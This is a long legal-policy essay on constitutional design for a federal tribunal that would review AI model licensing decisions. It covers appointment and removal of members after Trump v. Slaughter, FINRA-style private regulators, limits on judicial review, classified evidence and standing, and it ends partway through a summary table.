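Suppose an AI tribunal's decisions led to six appeals a year, and an appeals court had a 10% chance of reversing each one. The tribunal would have no reversals in more than half of all years. A much worse tribunal, with a 20% chance of reversal per appeal, would still have none in about one year out of four. Congress would need many years of results to tell the two apart, and by then the technology and the tribunal's members would have changed.

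Average times have the same weakness, since one dispute over classified evidence could double them. Congress would learn more from reading the decisions and checking whether the tribunal met its deadline in each case.

The existing tribunals' figures are more useful as warnings about design. The workplace commission had fewer cases and took longer over them, and the NRC waited for a staff review before beginning. In both, delay had causes other than a heavy caseload. The quorum failures apply even more directly to AI, because a vacancy that breaks the quorum stops a tribunal no matter how few cases it has.

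### The form that suits the example statute

All three Article I forms rest on the public-rights doctrine, so none of them would save the tribunal's power to impose binding fines or award compensation to the hospital. A specialist Article III court could hear all eight decisions, with a jury where the Constitution requires one. Congress could staff it with sitting judges part-time so that they would not be idle between cases, much as it let the Commerce Court's judges serve elsewhere. Such a court is the best alternative if the Supreme Court rules broadly against agency adjudication in *Sun Valley Orchards*. However, it could not give advance rulings on planned models, and its judges would probably all be lawyers.

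A legislative court could include engineers and give advance rulings, and the Tax Court's separation from the IRS is a good model. But a full bench of permanent judges would be excessive for a few cases a year. Congress could reduce the bench to a few part-time judges, but the court would then differ from a separate review body mainly in its name and its power to enforce its own orders.

For the example statute, the best choice is therefore a five-member review body outside the regulator. Three members would hear each case, one a lawyer and two with technical training, as on the NRC's boards. Appeals from their decisions should go straight to the D.C. Circuit. A second review by all five members would add months and could leave cases stalled, as the workplace commission's have been since 2023.

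The statute should also specify what happens when the tribunal cannot act. If the tribunal has too few members or misses its deadline, the regulator's refusal should become final so that the developer can appeal at once. In revocation cases, which the regulator brings, the statute should let the regulator go to a federal district court instead. Without that option, a president could protect a dangerous model by leaving seats on the tribunal empty.

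The NRC's estimates give a rough idea of the staff a tribunal would need. Under the NRC's proposed procedures, each contested proceeding would take about 3,450 hours of work by board members, their staff and the lawyers who draft appeal decisions. Six such cases a year would occupy about ten people full-time. AI cases might need more people, since the NRC assumed that only a third of its proceedings would reach an evidentiary hearing. Members could work on advance rulings when they have fewer cases.

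### Finding experts without ties to developers

A member with a conflict of interest usually recuses themselves from the case. That works poorly in an industry with only a handful of competitors. A member who owns shares in one developer would also have an interest in a rival's license, because a refusal would remove a competing product. The example statute should therefore bar technical members from holding a financial interest in any frontier developer, including unvested shares from a former employer.

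This rule would exclude many of the best-qualified people. Universities and the national laboratories could supply some part-time members, though research funding from developers also creates ties. Congress could also reduce the problem by requiring technical expertise for only three of the five seats. In a case on an unfamiliar subject, such as biological weapons, the tribunal could appoint a neutral expert whose report both sides could challenge. Because the expert would advise but not vote, a past connection with a developer would do less harm if the parties knew about it.

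### Models that change during the case

A developer might release a new version of its model, or add a safeguard, while the tribunal is still examining the old one. The case might never end if every change restarted the hearing, but a tribunal that ignored the changes could rule on software that nobody uses anymore.

The NRC faces a slower version of this problem, because applicants often amend their plans during a review. Its proposed rule would leave time for a second round of hearings on new issues, then set a date after which only critical issues could reopen the record. An AI tribunal could likewise rule on a fixed version of the model, identified in the application, and allow one update before the record closes. Any later change that might affect safety would need a new application, but the developer could rely on the earlier findings about everything it had not changed.

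Even the NRC's fastest track, at about six months, would be too slow for review of a refused deployment license. Sixty days seems possible if the regulator has to hand over its test logs on the first day and the tribunal hears witnesses only on disputed facts. Some models would still be obsolete by the time the tribunal ruled. The tribunal should therefore explain which test the model failed and what safeguard would have been enough, so that the developer can use the decision when building its next model.

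## Appointing, supervising and removing the tribunal's members

A developer that loses before the five-member tribunal will check who appointed the members, who can overrule them and who can fire them. A mistake on any of these points can undo a ruling even if the evidence supported it. The rules on all three come from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the President's powers, so a tribunal that satisfies Article III can still violate them.

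### Who may appoint a judge

The Appointments Clause covers anyone who holds a continuing federal office and exercises significant authority under federal law. The President nominates these officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress may instead let the President alone, a court of law or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers, who work under the direction of other officers. The clause does not cover ordinary employees.

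In *Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991), the Supreme Court applied these rules to the Tax Court, where a special trial judge appointed by the chief judge had heard a case about an alleged tax shelter. The justices held that special trial judges are officers because they run trials, take testimony and rule on evidence. All nine agreed that the chief judge could appoint them. Five reasoned that the Tax Court is a court of law, and four that it is an executive department with the chief judge as its head.

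*Lucia v. SEC* (2018) shows that an invalid appointment can force a case to be heard again. One of the SEC's administrative law judges had imposed a $300,000 penalty on Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser, and barred him from the industry for life. SEC staff had selected the judge, although only the commissioners could lawfully appoint an officer. The Supreme Court held that the judge was an officer because his role was essentially the same as that of the special trial judges in *Freytag*. It ordered a new hearing before a different official because the first had already decided the case. A developer that won the same remedy would have to start again, and its model would be several months older by then.

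The Secretary of Commerce appoints the patent judges who hear cases like *Oil States*. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), five justices held that these judges had more power than inferior officers may have, because no superior in the executive branch could change their decisions. The Court kept the patent board but let the director of the Patent Office, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, review its decisions.

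Under the example statute, nobody in the executive branch can reverse the tribunal before a case reaches the D.C. Circuit. The President must therefore nominate all five members, and the Senate must confirm them. If the Secretary of Commerce appointed them, *Arthrex* would require a superior who could overrule them, and that superior might also run the regulator. If the tribunal hires hearing officers, the members should appoint each one by a recorded vote. A neutral expert who writes a report for a single case does not hold a continuing office, so the tribunal can simply hire one.

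### Protection from dismissal before 2026

President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission, in 1933. The law let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt claimed none of these. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt. It described the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and held that Congress could protect officials who did such work from being removed without cause.

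*Wiener v. United States* (1958) extended that protection to the War Claims Commission, whose only job was to decide compensation claims for people the enemy had imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. Congress had said nothing about removing the Commission's members, but the Court inferred that the President could not fire them without cause.

In *Kuretski v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue Service* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered the opposite complaint, that adjudicators had too little protection from removal. Peter and Kathleen Kuretski owed more than $22,000 in tax, and the IRS planned to seize their home. They argued that Tax Court judges might favor the IRS because the President can remove them for cause. The court replied that the Tax Court is part of the executive branch, so a President who removed one of its judges would not be interfering with another branch. It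 added that no President appeared to have ever tried to remove a Tax Court judge.

Congress responded in 2015 by declaring the Tax Court independent of the executive branch. Two years later, the Tax Court rejected the D.C. Circuit's reasoning but also upheld the removal law. According to the tax blog Procedurally Taxing (2017), the court held that it was outside the executive branch but declined to say where it belonged. That question seemed to be of little practical importance until 2026.

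### What the Court decided in Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump fired the Federal Trade Commission's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so the President must be able to fire at will the officers who use it. He identified three executive powers at the commission: writing binding rules, enforcing the law through in-house adjudication, and suing in federal court. The second is a problem for an AI tribunal, whose main job would be adjudication. But the commission brings the cases it decides, whereas the regulator or a developer would bring the tribunal's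 cases.

Roberts left some room for a body like that. He distinguished *Wiener* as a case about a "solely adjudicatory body" that heard a limited category of claims. He also left open whether Congress may protect judges on "non-Article III courts" from dismissal, giving the Court of Federal Claims and the Tax Court as examples. Five justices joined the part of the opinion with that reservation, and Justice Thomas did not.

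The Regulatory Review's *Preserving the Adjudicative Capacity of Non-Article III Tribunals* (2026) says the decision left *Wiener* "relatively undisturbed". That is accurate but not very reassuring, because Roberts remarked that *Wiener*'s constitutional analysis was only "one brisk paragraph", and Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that this analysis rested on *Humphrey's Executor*. She also asked why adjudicators should be exempt, since the Court had said in 2013 that adjudication by executive agencies must be an exercise of executive power.

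The D.C. Circuit, which would hear the AI tribunal's appeals, relied on that same statement in *Kuretski*. An opponent of tenure protection could combine *Kuretski*, which places even legislative courts in the executive branch, with *Slaughter*, which lets the President fire officers who exercise executive power. The government has not yet made this argument about legislative courts. When its lawyer said at oral argument in *Slaughter* that the administration had not challenged those courts' protections in that case, Sotomayor answered "not yet", according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Justices Say an FTC Ruling for Trump Could Hit Tax Court*.

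On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the institution's "distinct historical tradition" (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). An AI tribunal would have no such tradition.

### A President who dislikes a developer

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but worried about businesses "out of favor with the party in control of the White House". He wrote that agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but that the White House now controls those agencies.

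Suppose the tribunal is about to rule that the regulator wrongly refused a license to a company whose chief executive has criticized the President. A President who can fire members at will could remove two of the three people hearing the case the day before the ruling. Reserving seats for the other party would not prevent this, because the President could fire those members too, which is how the Federal Trade Commission ended up with no Democrats.

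Protecting the members' tenure would guard much less against a President who favors a developer. The regulator's head would almost certainly serve at the President's pleasure, and the President could press for the favored company's license. Under the example statute, only the applicant can challenge a license decision before the tribunal, and a company that got the license it wanted would have no reason to do so.

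A drafter who wants to protect the tribunal's members from removal should make the tribunal resemble the War Claims Commission as closely as possible. The tribunal should not write safety standards or start cases. It should also leave investigations of serious incidents to the regulator, because conducting them would weaken the claim that its members only adjudicate.

*Slaughter* also makes the tribunal's name more important, because Roberts's reservation mentions courts. Congress could establish the same five-member body as a "court of record" under Article I, the wording it used for the Tax Court in 1969. The label may not persuade a judge who accepts *Kuretski*, but using it has almost no downside.

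The example statute's severability clause could also help by instructing courts to remove any improper executive powers from the tribunal and keep its members' removal protection. Roberts noted that the Court usually strikes out the removal protection and leaves the agency in place. A group of senators argued for the opposite remedy in a brief from Senator Van Hollen's office about the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. They said a court should remove any improper executive powers the board has and keep its members' protection.

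### An industry regulator modeled on FINRA

Another way to limit the President's control is to let a private body make some of the decisions. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a nonprofit corporation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing such a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). Senator Dave McCormick also supports the idea.

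Hassabis wants an industry-funded board of independent technical experts to review models, with the national laboratories helping to design the tests, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC would oversee the new body under the administration's version.

Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a more detailed plan. It argues that after *Slaughter* any government supervisor answers to the President, but that the President cannot remove the members of a private board. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A developer could appeal an enforcement decision to the board, then to the government supervisor, and then to a federal court.

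The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against business regulation, thinks FINRA itself is unconstitutional. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that people who examine firms, write rules and enforce federal law exercise executive power, so they must be appointed under the Appointments Clause. FINRA has no officers appointed that way. "The presidency can't be privatized," he writes. The foundation made the same argument in July in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

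The D.C. Circuit has taken a narrower approach. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through a fast procedure that would have put it out of the securities business before the SEC reviewed the merits. The court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before that review, reasoning that a private body probably may not exercise so much power without the government's prior approval. It let FINRA's hearing continue and did not decide whether FINRA's officials needed a constitutional appointment.

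The Supreme Court approved a smaller private role in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private company estimates how much the fund needs each quarter. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the company only advises and the FCC makes the decision.

Together, the two cases suggest that a private body could test models and recommend refusing a license, but that a government official would have to adopt the refusal before it took effect. Mark Thomas's plan meets much of this requirement, because the supervisor would approve every rule and, Thomas expects, handle suspensions and large fines. But a model would have to pass the private body's tests before deployment. If a failed test kept a model off the market while its developer waited for the supervisor's decision, the developer would have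 an objection like Alpine's.

Government supervision is a weaker answer to Morgan, whose complaint is about who appoints the people using the power. Mark Thomas suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors. If a court considered them officers, naming them in the statute would worsen the appointment problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officers itself.

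The supervision also removes much of the independence that makes a private board attractive, because the supervisor has the last word and the President can fire the supervisor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described this tension in August 2026 and recommended that private bodies do the testing while the government keeps every decision that forces a company to do something. The example statute could divide the work the same way, with private evaluators supplying evidence and the tribunal ruling on it.

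### The safest terms and what they give up

The least risky design lets the President nominate every member, subject to Senate confirmation, and fire them at will. This satisfies *Arthrex* and *Slaughter*, but it leaves members with no legal protection against a President who wants a different result.

Making the members inferior officers would be a poor way to restore their independence. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), as Lawfare notes, the Court let Congress limit the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. But under *Arthrex* a political superior could then overrule the members, and *Slaughter* left open whether the President can fire inferior officers directly. A federal appeals court was due in the fall of 2026 to consider the firing of two immigration judges, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

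Congress could instead copy the Tax Court's limits on removal, and provide for removal at will if a court strikes them down. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that an invalid limit on removal does not automatically void what a properly appointed official has done. The challenger has to show that the limit caused harm. But a mistake in appointment led to a new hearing in *Lucia*, so the drafter can accept some legal risk on removal and should avoid any on appointment. The main drawback of copying the limits would be delay, because a developer can challenge the tribunal's structure in a district court before the tribunal rules.

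If the members' protection from removal fails, some safeguards would remain. The President would still need the Senate's consent to replace a fired member. The statute could assign members to cases at random, require signed reasons, and ban private contact with the White House about a pending case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

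Firing the whole tribunal would not leave a developer the President dislikes without recourse either. Under the rule for a tribunal that cannot act, the developer could go straight to the D.C. Circuit, whose judges the President cannot fire. But the court would then have only the regulator's record, without the tribunal's findings on a disputed safety test.

The threat of removal may be harder to guard against than an actual firing. Members who want to keep their seats might rule cautiously to avoid displeasing the President, and the D.C. Circuit would ordinarily accept their findings of fact under substantial-evidence review.

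## What judicial review Congress can limit and what it must leave

The D.C. Circuit can protect a developer from a tribunal under political pressure only if Congress lets the court examine the questions that matter. Congress would have respectable reasons to limit that review, because appeals take months, classified tests are hard to litigate, and few judges know much about AI.

### The argument for no review at all

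Read literally, *Murray's Lessee* and *Bakelite* let Congress decide whether courts hear matters of public right at all, so Congress could make the tribunal's decisions final. The argument is that if Congress could grant or refuse each license by passing a bill, it can instead assign those decisions to a tribunal with no court review.

Some past practice fits this reading. For much of the twentieth century, federal law barred veterans from appealing a denial of benefits to any court, and Congress did not create the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims until 1988. Merrill (2011), in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*, reports that nineteenth-century courts likewise would not review the Land Office's decisions about land the government still owned, however unlawful those decisions were.

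But veterans and settlers were seeking the government's money and land, whereas a developer fighting a revocation wants to keep its own business. The debtor in *Murray's Lessee* could also have a federal judge review his case, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether Congress could have denied him that review.

Golden and Lee think the Bill of Rights can require an Article III court even for public rights. For example, they argue that under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines, an Article III court should have the final say on a punitive fine or career ban that changes a person's life. That reasoning would apply more easily to an order barring an executive from the AI industry than to a fine that a large company could absorb.

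Even the ban on veterans' appeals did not cover every claim. In *Johnson v. Robison* (1974), a conscientious objector challenged the law that reserved certain education benefits for people who had served in the military. The ban barred courts from reviewing any question of law or fact that the veterans' agency had decided. The Supreme Court heard his case anyway, reasoning that he was challenging an act of Congress rather than an agency's decision under it, but it ruled against him on the merits.

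### The injured worker in Crowell

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Crowell v. Benson* (1932) shows more precisely what Congress can take from judges. A 1927 law required employers to compensate workers injured on navigable waters, even if the employer was not at fault. An official called a deputy commissioner decided the claims, and his orders became final after 30 days.

Knudsen claimed compensation from Benson, who replied that Knudsen did not work for him. Whether he did was unclear because working relationships in Alabama's boat industry were informal, according to the Federal Judicial Center. The deputy commissioner, Letus Crowell, heard evidence, some of it inadmissible in court, and ruled for Knudsen. Benson went to District Judge Robert Ervin, who ignored Crowell's record, held a new trial and found that Knudsen had not been Benson's employee.

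The Supreme Court upheld Ervin's decision by five votes to three, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes accepted most of the compensation system even though the dispute concerned a private right. Officials could decide how an accident happened, how badly it hurt the worker and whether he had been drunk. Courts had to accept those findings unless no evidence supported them or the hearing had been unfair. Hughes compared the officials to the masters and commissioners who had long helped judges work out damages. The courts kept full authority over questions of law.

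Hughes treated two facts differently, namely whether the injury occurred on navigable waters and whether an employment relationship existed. Congress's power to pass the law came from its authority over maritime matters, and Hughes thought it depended on both facts. If an official's findings on them were final, he could extend his own power beyond what the Constitution allowed. Hughes warned that "finality as to facts becomes in effect finality in law". A judge therefore had to decide both facts independently, on evidence presented in court. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, argued that Congress had not authorized a second trial.

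A developer might cite this part of *Crowell* to demand a new trial in court on whether its model meets the example statute's threshold of 10²⁷ operations, on the ground that the tribunal has no authority over smaller models. The argument would probably fail because Congress chose the threshold and could change it, whereas the facts in *Crowell* marked the limits of Congress's own power. Justice Brennan's plurality opinion in *Northern Pipeline* also noted that later cases had undermined the requirement of a new trial on such facts.

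Not all of Hughes's reasoning applies to the tribunal either. He stressed that officials relieved the courts of "a most serious burden". They disposed of 30,489 cases in the year to June 1931, and only 102 challenges were pending in the district courts when it ended. An AI tribunal might hear six cases a year, which the courts could easily handle themselves, so its defenders would have to justify it on grounds of expertise and speed.

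### How judges came to treat agencies like juries

Before 1906, federal courts either had no power to review an official's decision or decided the whole case again. After that, as Merrill shows, they began to review agencies much as an appeals court reviews a trial.

Full retrials nearly ruined the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. A railroad that lost before the commission could produce new evidence in court, and the average case took four years. In 1897 the first Justice Harlan, whose grandson wrote *Glidden*, complained that the Supreme Court had gone far toward making the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

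The Hepburn Act of 1906 made the commission's orders on future rates take effect automatically unless a court stopped them. Senators argued for nearly four months about how much power to leave the courts, then passed the act without addressing the question. Even those who wanted the least review conceded that a railroad must be able to show a court that a rate was so low it amounted to confiscation.

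The Supreme Court then narrowed its review on its own. In *ICC v. Illinois Central* (1910), it said courts would check whether an order was constitutional, whether it was within the commission's authority, and whether the commission had used that authority unreasonably, but not whether the order was wise. Two years later, the Court required only "substantial evidence" for the commission's findings, a test it took from the review of jury verdicts.

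Legal History Blog's *Halbhuber on the State-Law Origins of Appellate Review* (2025) reports a rival account that the appellate review model came from state law. Merrill had allowed for this possibility, since many state courts reviewed agencies' records by a procedure that federal courts did not then use against the executive branch.

On either account, judges developed the substantial-evidence test for practical reasons, which suggests that Congress may choose a different one. But in *Illinois Central* the Court described the three checks as essential to judicial power and beyond Congress's reach. It insisted on that minimum even while narrowing its own review, and in a case about the railroads' private business. Merrill points out that the commission's rate orders set what one private company paid another and replaced a common-law suit, so they are hard to explain as public rights.

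### Test results and forecasts

Suppose the regulator's testers got a model to produce working instructions for a cyberattack in 12 of 200 attempts. The developer's testers got none in 200 attempts, and the tribunal believes the regulator. Under substantial-evidence review, the D.C. Circuit would look at the whole record but would not decide which team ran the better test. If the tribunal had ignored the developer's results, the court would probably send the case back.

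Congress might want to bar review of facts altogether. The Supreme Court enforced such a bar in *Patel v. Garland* (2022). An immigration judge had denied Pankajkumar Patel relief from deportation after finding that he had lied about being a citizen on a driver's license application. The justices held, 5–4, that no court could review that finding. But the statute still let courts hear constitutional claims and questions of law, and the government could have refused Patel relief even if he was eligible. A developer that meets the published standards is entitled to its license, so *Patel* is weaker support for barring review of facts in licensing cases.

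A dispute over a training license involves a forecast, and courts defer even more to those. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would not leak. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent, reasoning that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at its most deferential". The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, which helped its case.

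The Court repeated the point in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railroad in Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency for not adequately studying the oil drilling and refining that the railroad would encourage. The justices reversed and told courts not to micromanage an agency's reasonable choices about such a study. The statute in that case requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not require any particular decision. The licensing law, by contrast, would set standards that an applicant can meet or fail, so a court should review somewhat more closely whether the tribunal applied them.

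Even when courts defer to an agency's judgment, the agency must explain its decision. Less than three weeks after *Baltimore Gas*, the Court rejected the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because officials had not explained why they did not require airbags alone. A tribunal that predicts a model will be dangerous should similarly explain why a narrower license with extra safeguards would not be enough.

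### What the statute means

*Loper Bright* (2024) arose after the government required herring fishermen to pay for observers who monitored their catch. Under a 1984 precedent, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled that precedent and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

Congress can still leave choices to the regulator. If the law lets the regulator define "adequate safeguard" by rule, a court will check only that the definition is reasonable and within the power Congress granted. Ordering courts to accept the tribunal's reading of every unclear term would be much riskier. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress can amend, but he also discussed the courts' constitutional role. Justice Thomas wrote separately that compulsory deference violates the separation of powers.

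The regulator and the tribunal may also disagree about the meaning of a safety standard. When this happened in workplace safety, the Supreme Court held in *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991) that courts should defer to the Labor Department, which writes the rules, rather than to the review commission. The Court has since narrowed that kind of deference. The example statute should still specify that neither body's reading binds the court. Otherwise the regulator could lose before the tribunal and then win on appeal because the court defers to its reading.

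### Constitutional claims and attacks on the tribunal

The Central Intelligence Agency fired an employee, known in court as John Doe, after he told it he was gay. The law let the agency's director dismiss any employee whenever he considered it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States". In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this wording gave courts no standard for reviewing the director's judgment. The Court still allowed Doe to argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. It requires Congress to state very clearly any intent to bar courts from hearing such claims, because barring them would raise a serious constitutional question.

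*Webster* suggests that Congress could exempt some AI permissions from most judicial review by giving the regulator wide discretion over them. A developer could still allege that officials denied it permission because of its executives' politics, but it would need evidence of that motive, which the regulator would have a strong incentive to conceal.

Some developers will object to the tribunal itself, such as how its members were appointed. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), a maker of police body cameras wanted to raise such an objection without waiting for the Federal Trade Commission to finish its case. The Supreme Court unanimously let the company go straight to a district court. Justice Kagan reasoned that being subjected to an illegitimate proceeding is itself an injury, which an appeal at the end cannot undo. She added that commissioners have no special expertise in whether their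 own agency is constitutional.

In *Axon*, the Supreme Court interpreted what Congress had implied about which court hears constitutional objections to an agency's structure, so Congress can probably choose another court if it does so expressly. The example statute should send these objections directly to the D.C. Circuit as soon as a case begins, so that a developer still gets an early hearing, but it should not automatically pause the tribunal's proceedings.

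### Raising an objection years later

Regulations often become hard to challenge after a fixed period. Suppose the regulator adopts a rule that computing used to generate training data counts toward the licensing threshold. A developer misses the 60-day deadline for challenging the rule and trains a model without a license. When the government sues for a fine, the developer argues that the rule is wrong.

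Under *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the developer could probably make that argument. The case was a private lawsuit over unsolicited faxes. The FCC had issued an order excluding online fax services from the law restricting such faxes, and a statute gave the courts of appeals exclusive power to determine whether such orders were valid. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that the district court still had to interpret the fax law for itself, because Congress had not expressly forbidden it to do so.

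Congress could expressly forbid such a challenge in an enforcement case, as it has for many rules under the Clean Air Act. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld a harsh version of this bar. It let the government prosecute meat sellers for breaking wartime price limits without letting them argue at trial that the limits were invalid, because they could have challenged the limits earlier in a special court. *Yakus* is good support for barring a developer from challenging a refusal it received and chose not to appeal, but weaker support for holding a company to a rule that became final before the company existed.

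### The exemption for export controls

The Commerce Department can already make decisions about a developer's model that are exempt from most judicial review. *Administrative procedure*, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts the department's export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act's main rules on rulemaking and hearings, and from its entire chapter on judicial review. The listed exceptions mainly concern penalties. A developer subject to an order like the one in June 2026 therefore cannot bring the usual claim that officials acted arbitrarily or without enough evidence.

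It could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the department plainly exceeded its powers. A Chinese textile company tried the second argument after the department restricted exports to it over alleged forced labor. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that the exemption ruled out ordinary review. The court then considered only whether officials had violated a clear statutory command, and refused an injunction. The Supreme Court has compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a long throw in football that rarely succeeds.

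The exemption looks fairly secure. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld a similar exemption in an earlier export law, partly because courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded their authority. The case therefore supports Congress's power to remove much of judicial review, but not all of it.

No developer appears to have tested the exemption by suing over the June order. Anthropic's models returned within three weeks, so a court would probably have had little time to act. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* suggests a broader reason for companies' reluctance to sue, which is that large firms confident of their access to officials may gain more from influencing executive discretion than from comprehensive regulation.

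If Congress created the licensing tribunal and left section 4821 unchanged, an administration that expected to lose before the tribunal could use export controls instead. The licensing law should therefore bar the Commerce Department from using those controls to block domestic release of a licensed model, or let the developer appeal such an order to the D.C. Circuit. The Atomic Energy Act is a better model for protecting secrets. In *42 USC 2231*, Congress kept ordinary judicial review for nuclear decisions and told the regulator to write parallel procedures for cases involving protected information.

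### Where to appeal, and how quickly

Congress may send all appeals to one court, since it decides which lower courts exist and which cases they hear. But a narrow venue rule can split a dispute between two courts, as happened to Anthropic in 2026. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated the company a supply-chain risk in March. According to the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment, Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on using its model for lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the company won in a California federal court on March 26 but also had to challenge the designation in Washington.

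The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation on April 8. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a conflict. The court expedited the case but did not rule until September 25, when it decided for the government, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

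Nearly seven months passed between the designation and the ruling. For a developer with a model on the market, the decision on a stay, which suspends an order during the appeal, could matter more than the final result. Congress may make stays difficult to get. The law in *Crowell* allowed one only if the employer would otherwise suffer irreparable damage. In *Yakus*, the Supreme Court accepted a complete ban on temporary relief, but the ban was a wartime measure to control inflation. In peacetime, a court would be reluctant to find that Congress had removed judges' traditional power to grant stays. In a 1942 radio licensing case, the Supreme Court refused to read a statute that did not mention stays as removing that power.

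A stay does little for a developer whose first application is refused, because suspending the refusal does not grant a license. That developer needs a fast appeal, so the example statute should require the D.C. Circuit to expedite these cases. However, a fixed deadline for the judges' decision could raise a separate constitutional objection.

The 30-day limit for appeals is safe if it starts when the developer receives the decision. Courts may still excuse a late filing. In *Boechler v. Commissioner* (2022), a law firm missed a 30-day deadline in the Tax Court by one day, and the Supreme Court held that the Tax Court could excuse the delay for good reason because Congress had not clearly made the deadline absolute.

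### Evidence the developer cannot see

In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The statute barred judicial review of the President's decision. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the bar did not cover a claim about unfair procedure. The court said the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond, though it could withhold classified evidence.

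The same court recently ruled partly for a drone maker that the Pentagon had designated a Chinese military company, because the government had not publicly explained its decision, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*.

An AI regulator could probably keep the exact questions in a classified cyber test from a developer, but it would have to disclose enough for the developer to respond. It is not enough to say that the model failed, but it might be enough to say that the model found and exploited an unknown flaw in a common web server. The judges should see the whole record, and the example statute could also let a lawyer with a security clearance examine it for the developer.

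### Who may challenge a license

Developers that lose a license can sue, and competitors sometimes can too. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a station appeal a license that the commission had granted to a rival, because the statute allowed appeals by people whose interests the decision harmed. A similar provision for AI would somewhat restrain a regulator that favored one company, though developers would also use it to delay each other's models.

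Members of the public who think a model is too dangerous will find it harder to sue. Article III requires them to show that the license has injured them or is about to, and that a ruling could help. Doctors who opposed the abortion drug mifepristone could not show this in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), because they neither prescribed nor used it. A person who fears that a model will help terrorists shares that fear with everyone else, so a court would probably dismiss that person's suit. A hospital that criminals had already attacked using an earlier version of the model would have a better chance.

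Congress cannot remove the requirement that people suing in federal court show an injury, but the tribunal is not an Article III court, so Congress could choose who may appear before it. Congress may also restrict appeals to parties to the tribunal's proceeding. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a landowner opposed a license for a nuclear waste storage site. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that they could not challenge the license in court because they had not become parties to the licensing proceeding.

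The example statute lets only the applicant contest a license decision. A modest change would let outsiders submit technical evidence to the tribunal by a fixed date and let the tribunal admit outsiders with a concrete stake as parties.

People without such a stake can still sue for information. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued in federal court for records of the administration's "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. Such a suit might expose favoritism but cannot overturn a license.

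### Safe limits and doubtful ones

These predictions apply to disputes over licenses. Fines and compensation need more court involvement.

| Limit on review | Would it survive? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals go only to the D.C. Circuit | Yes | High |
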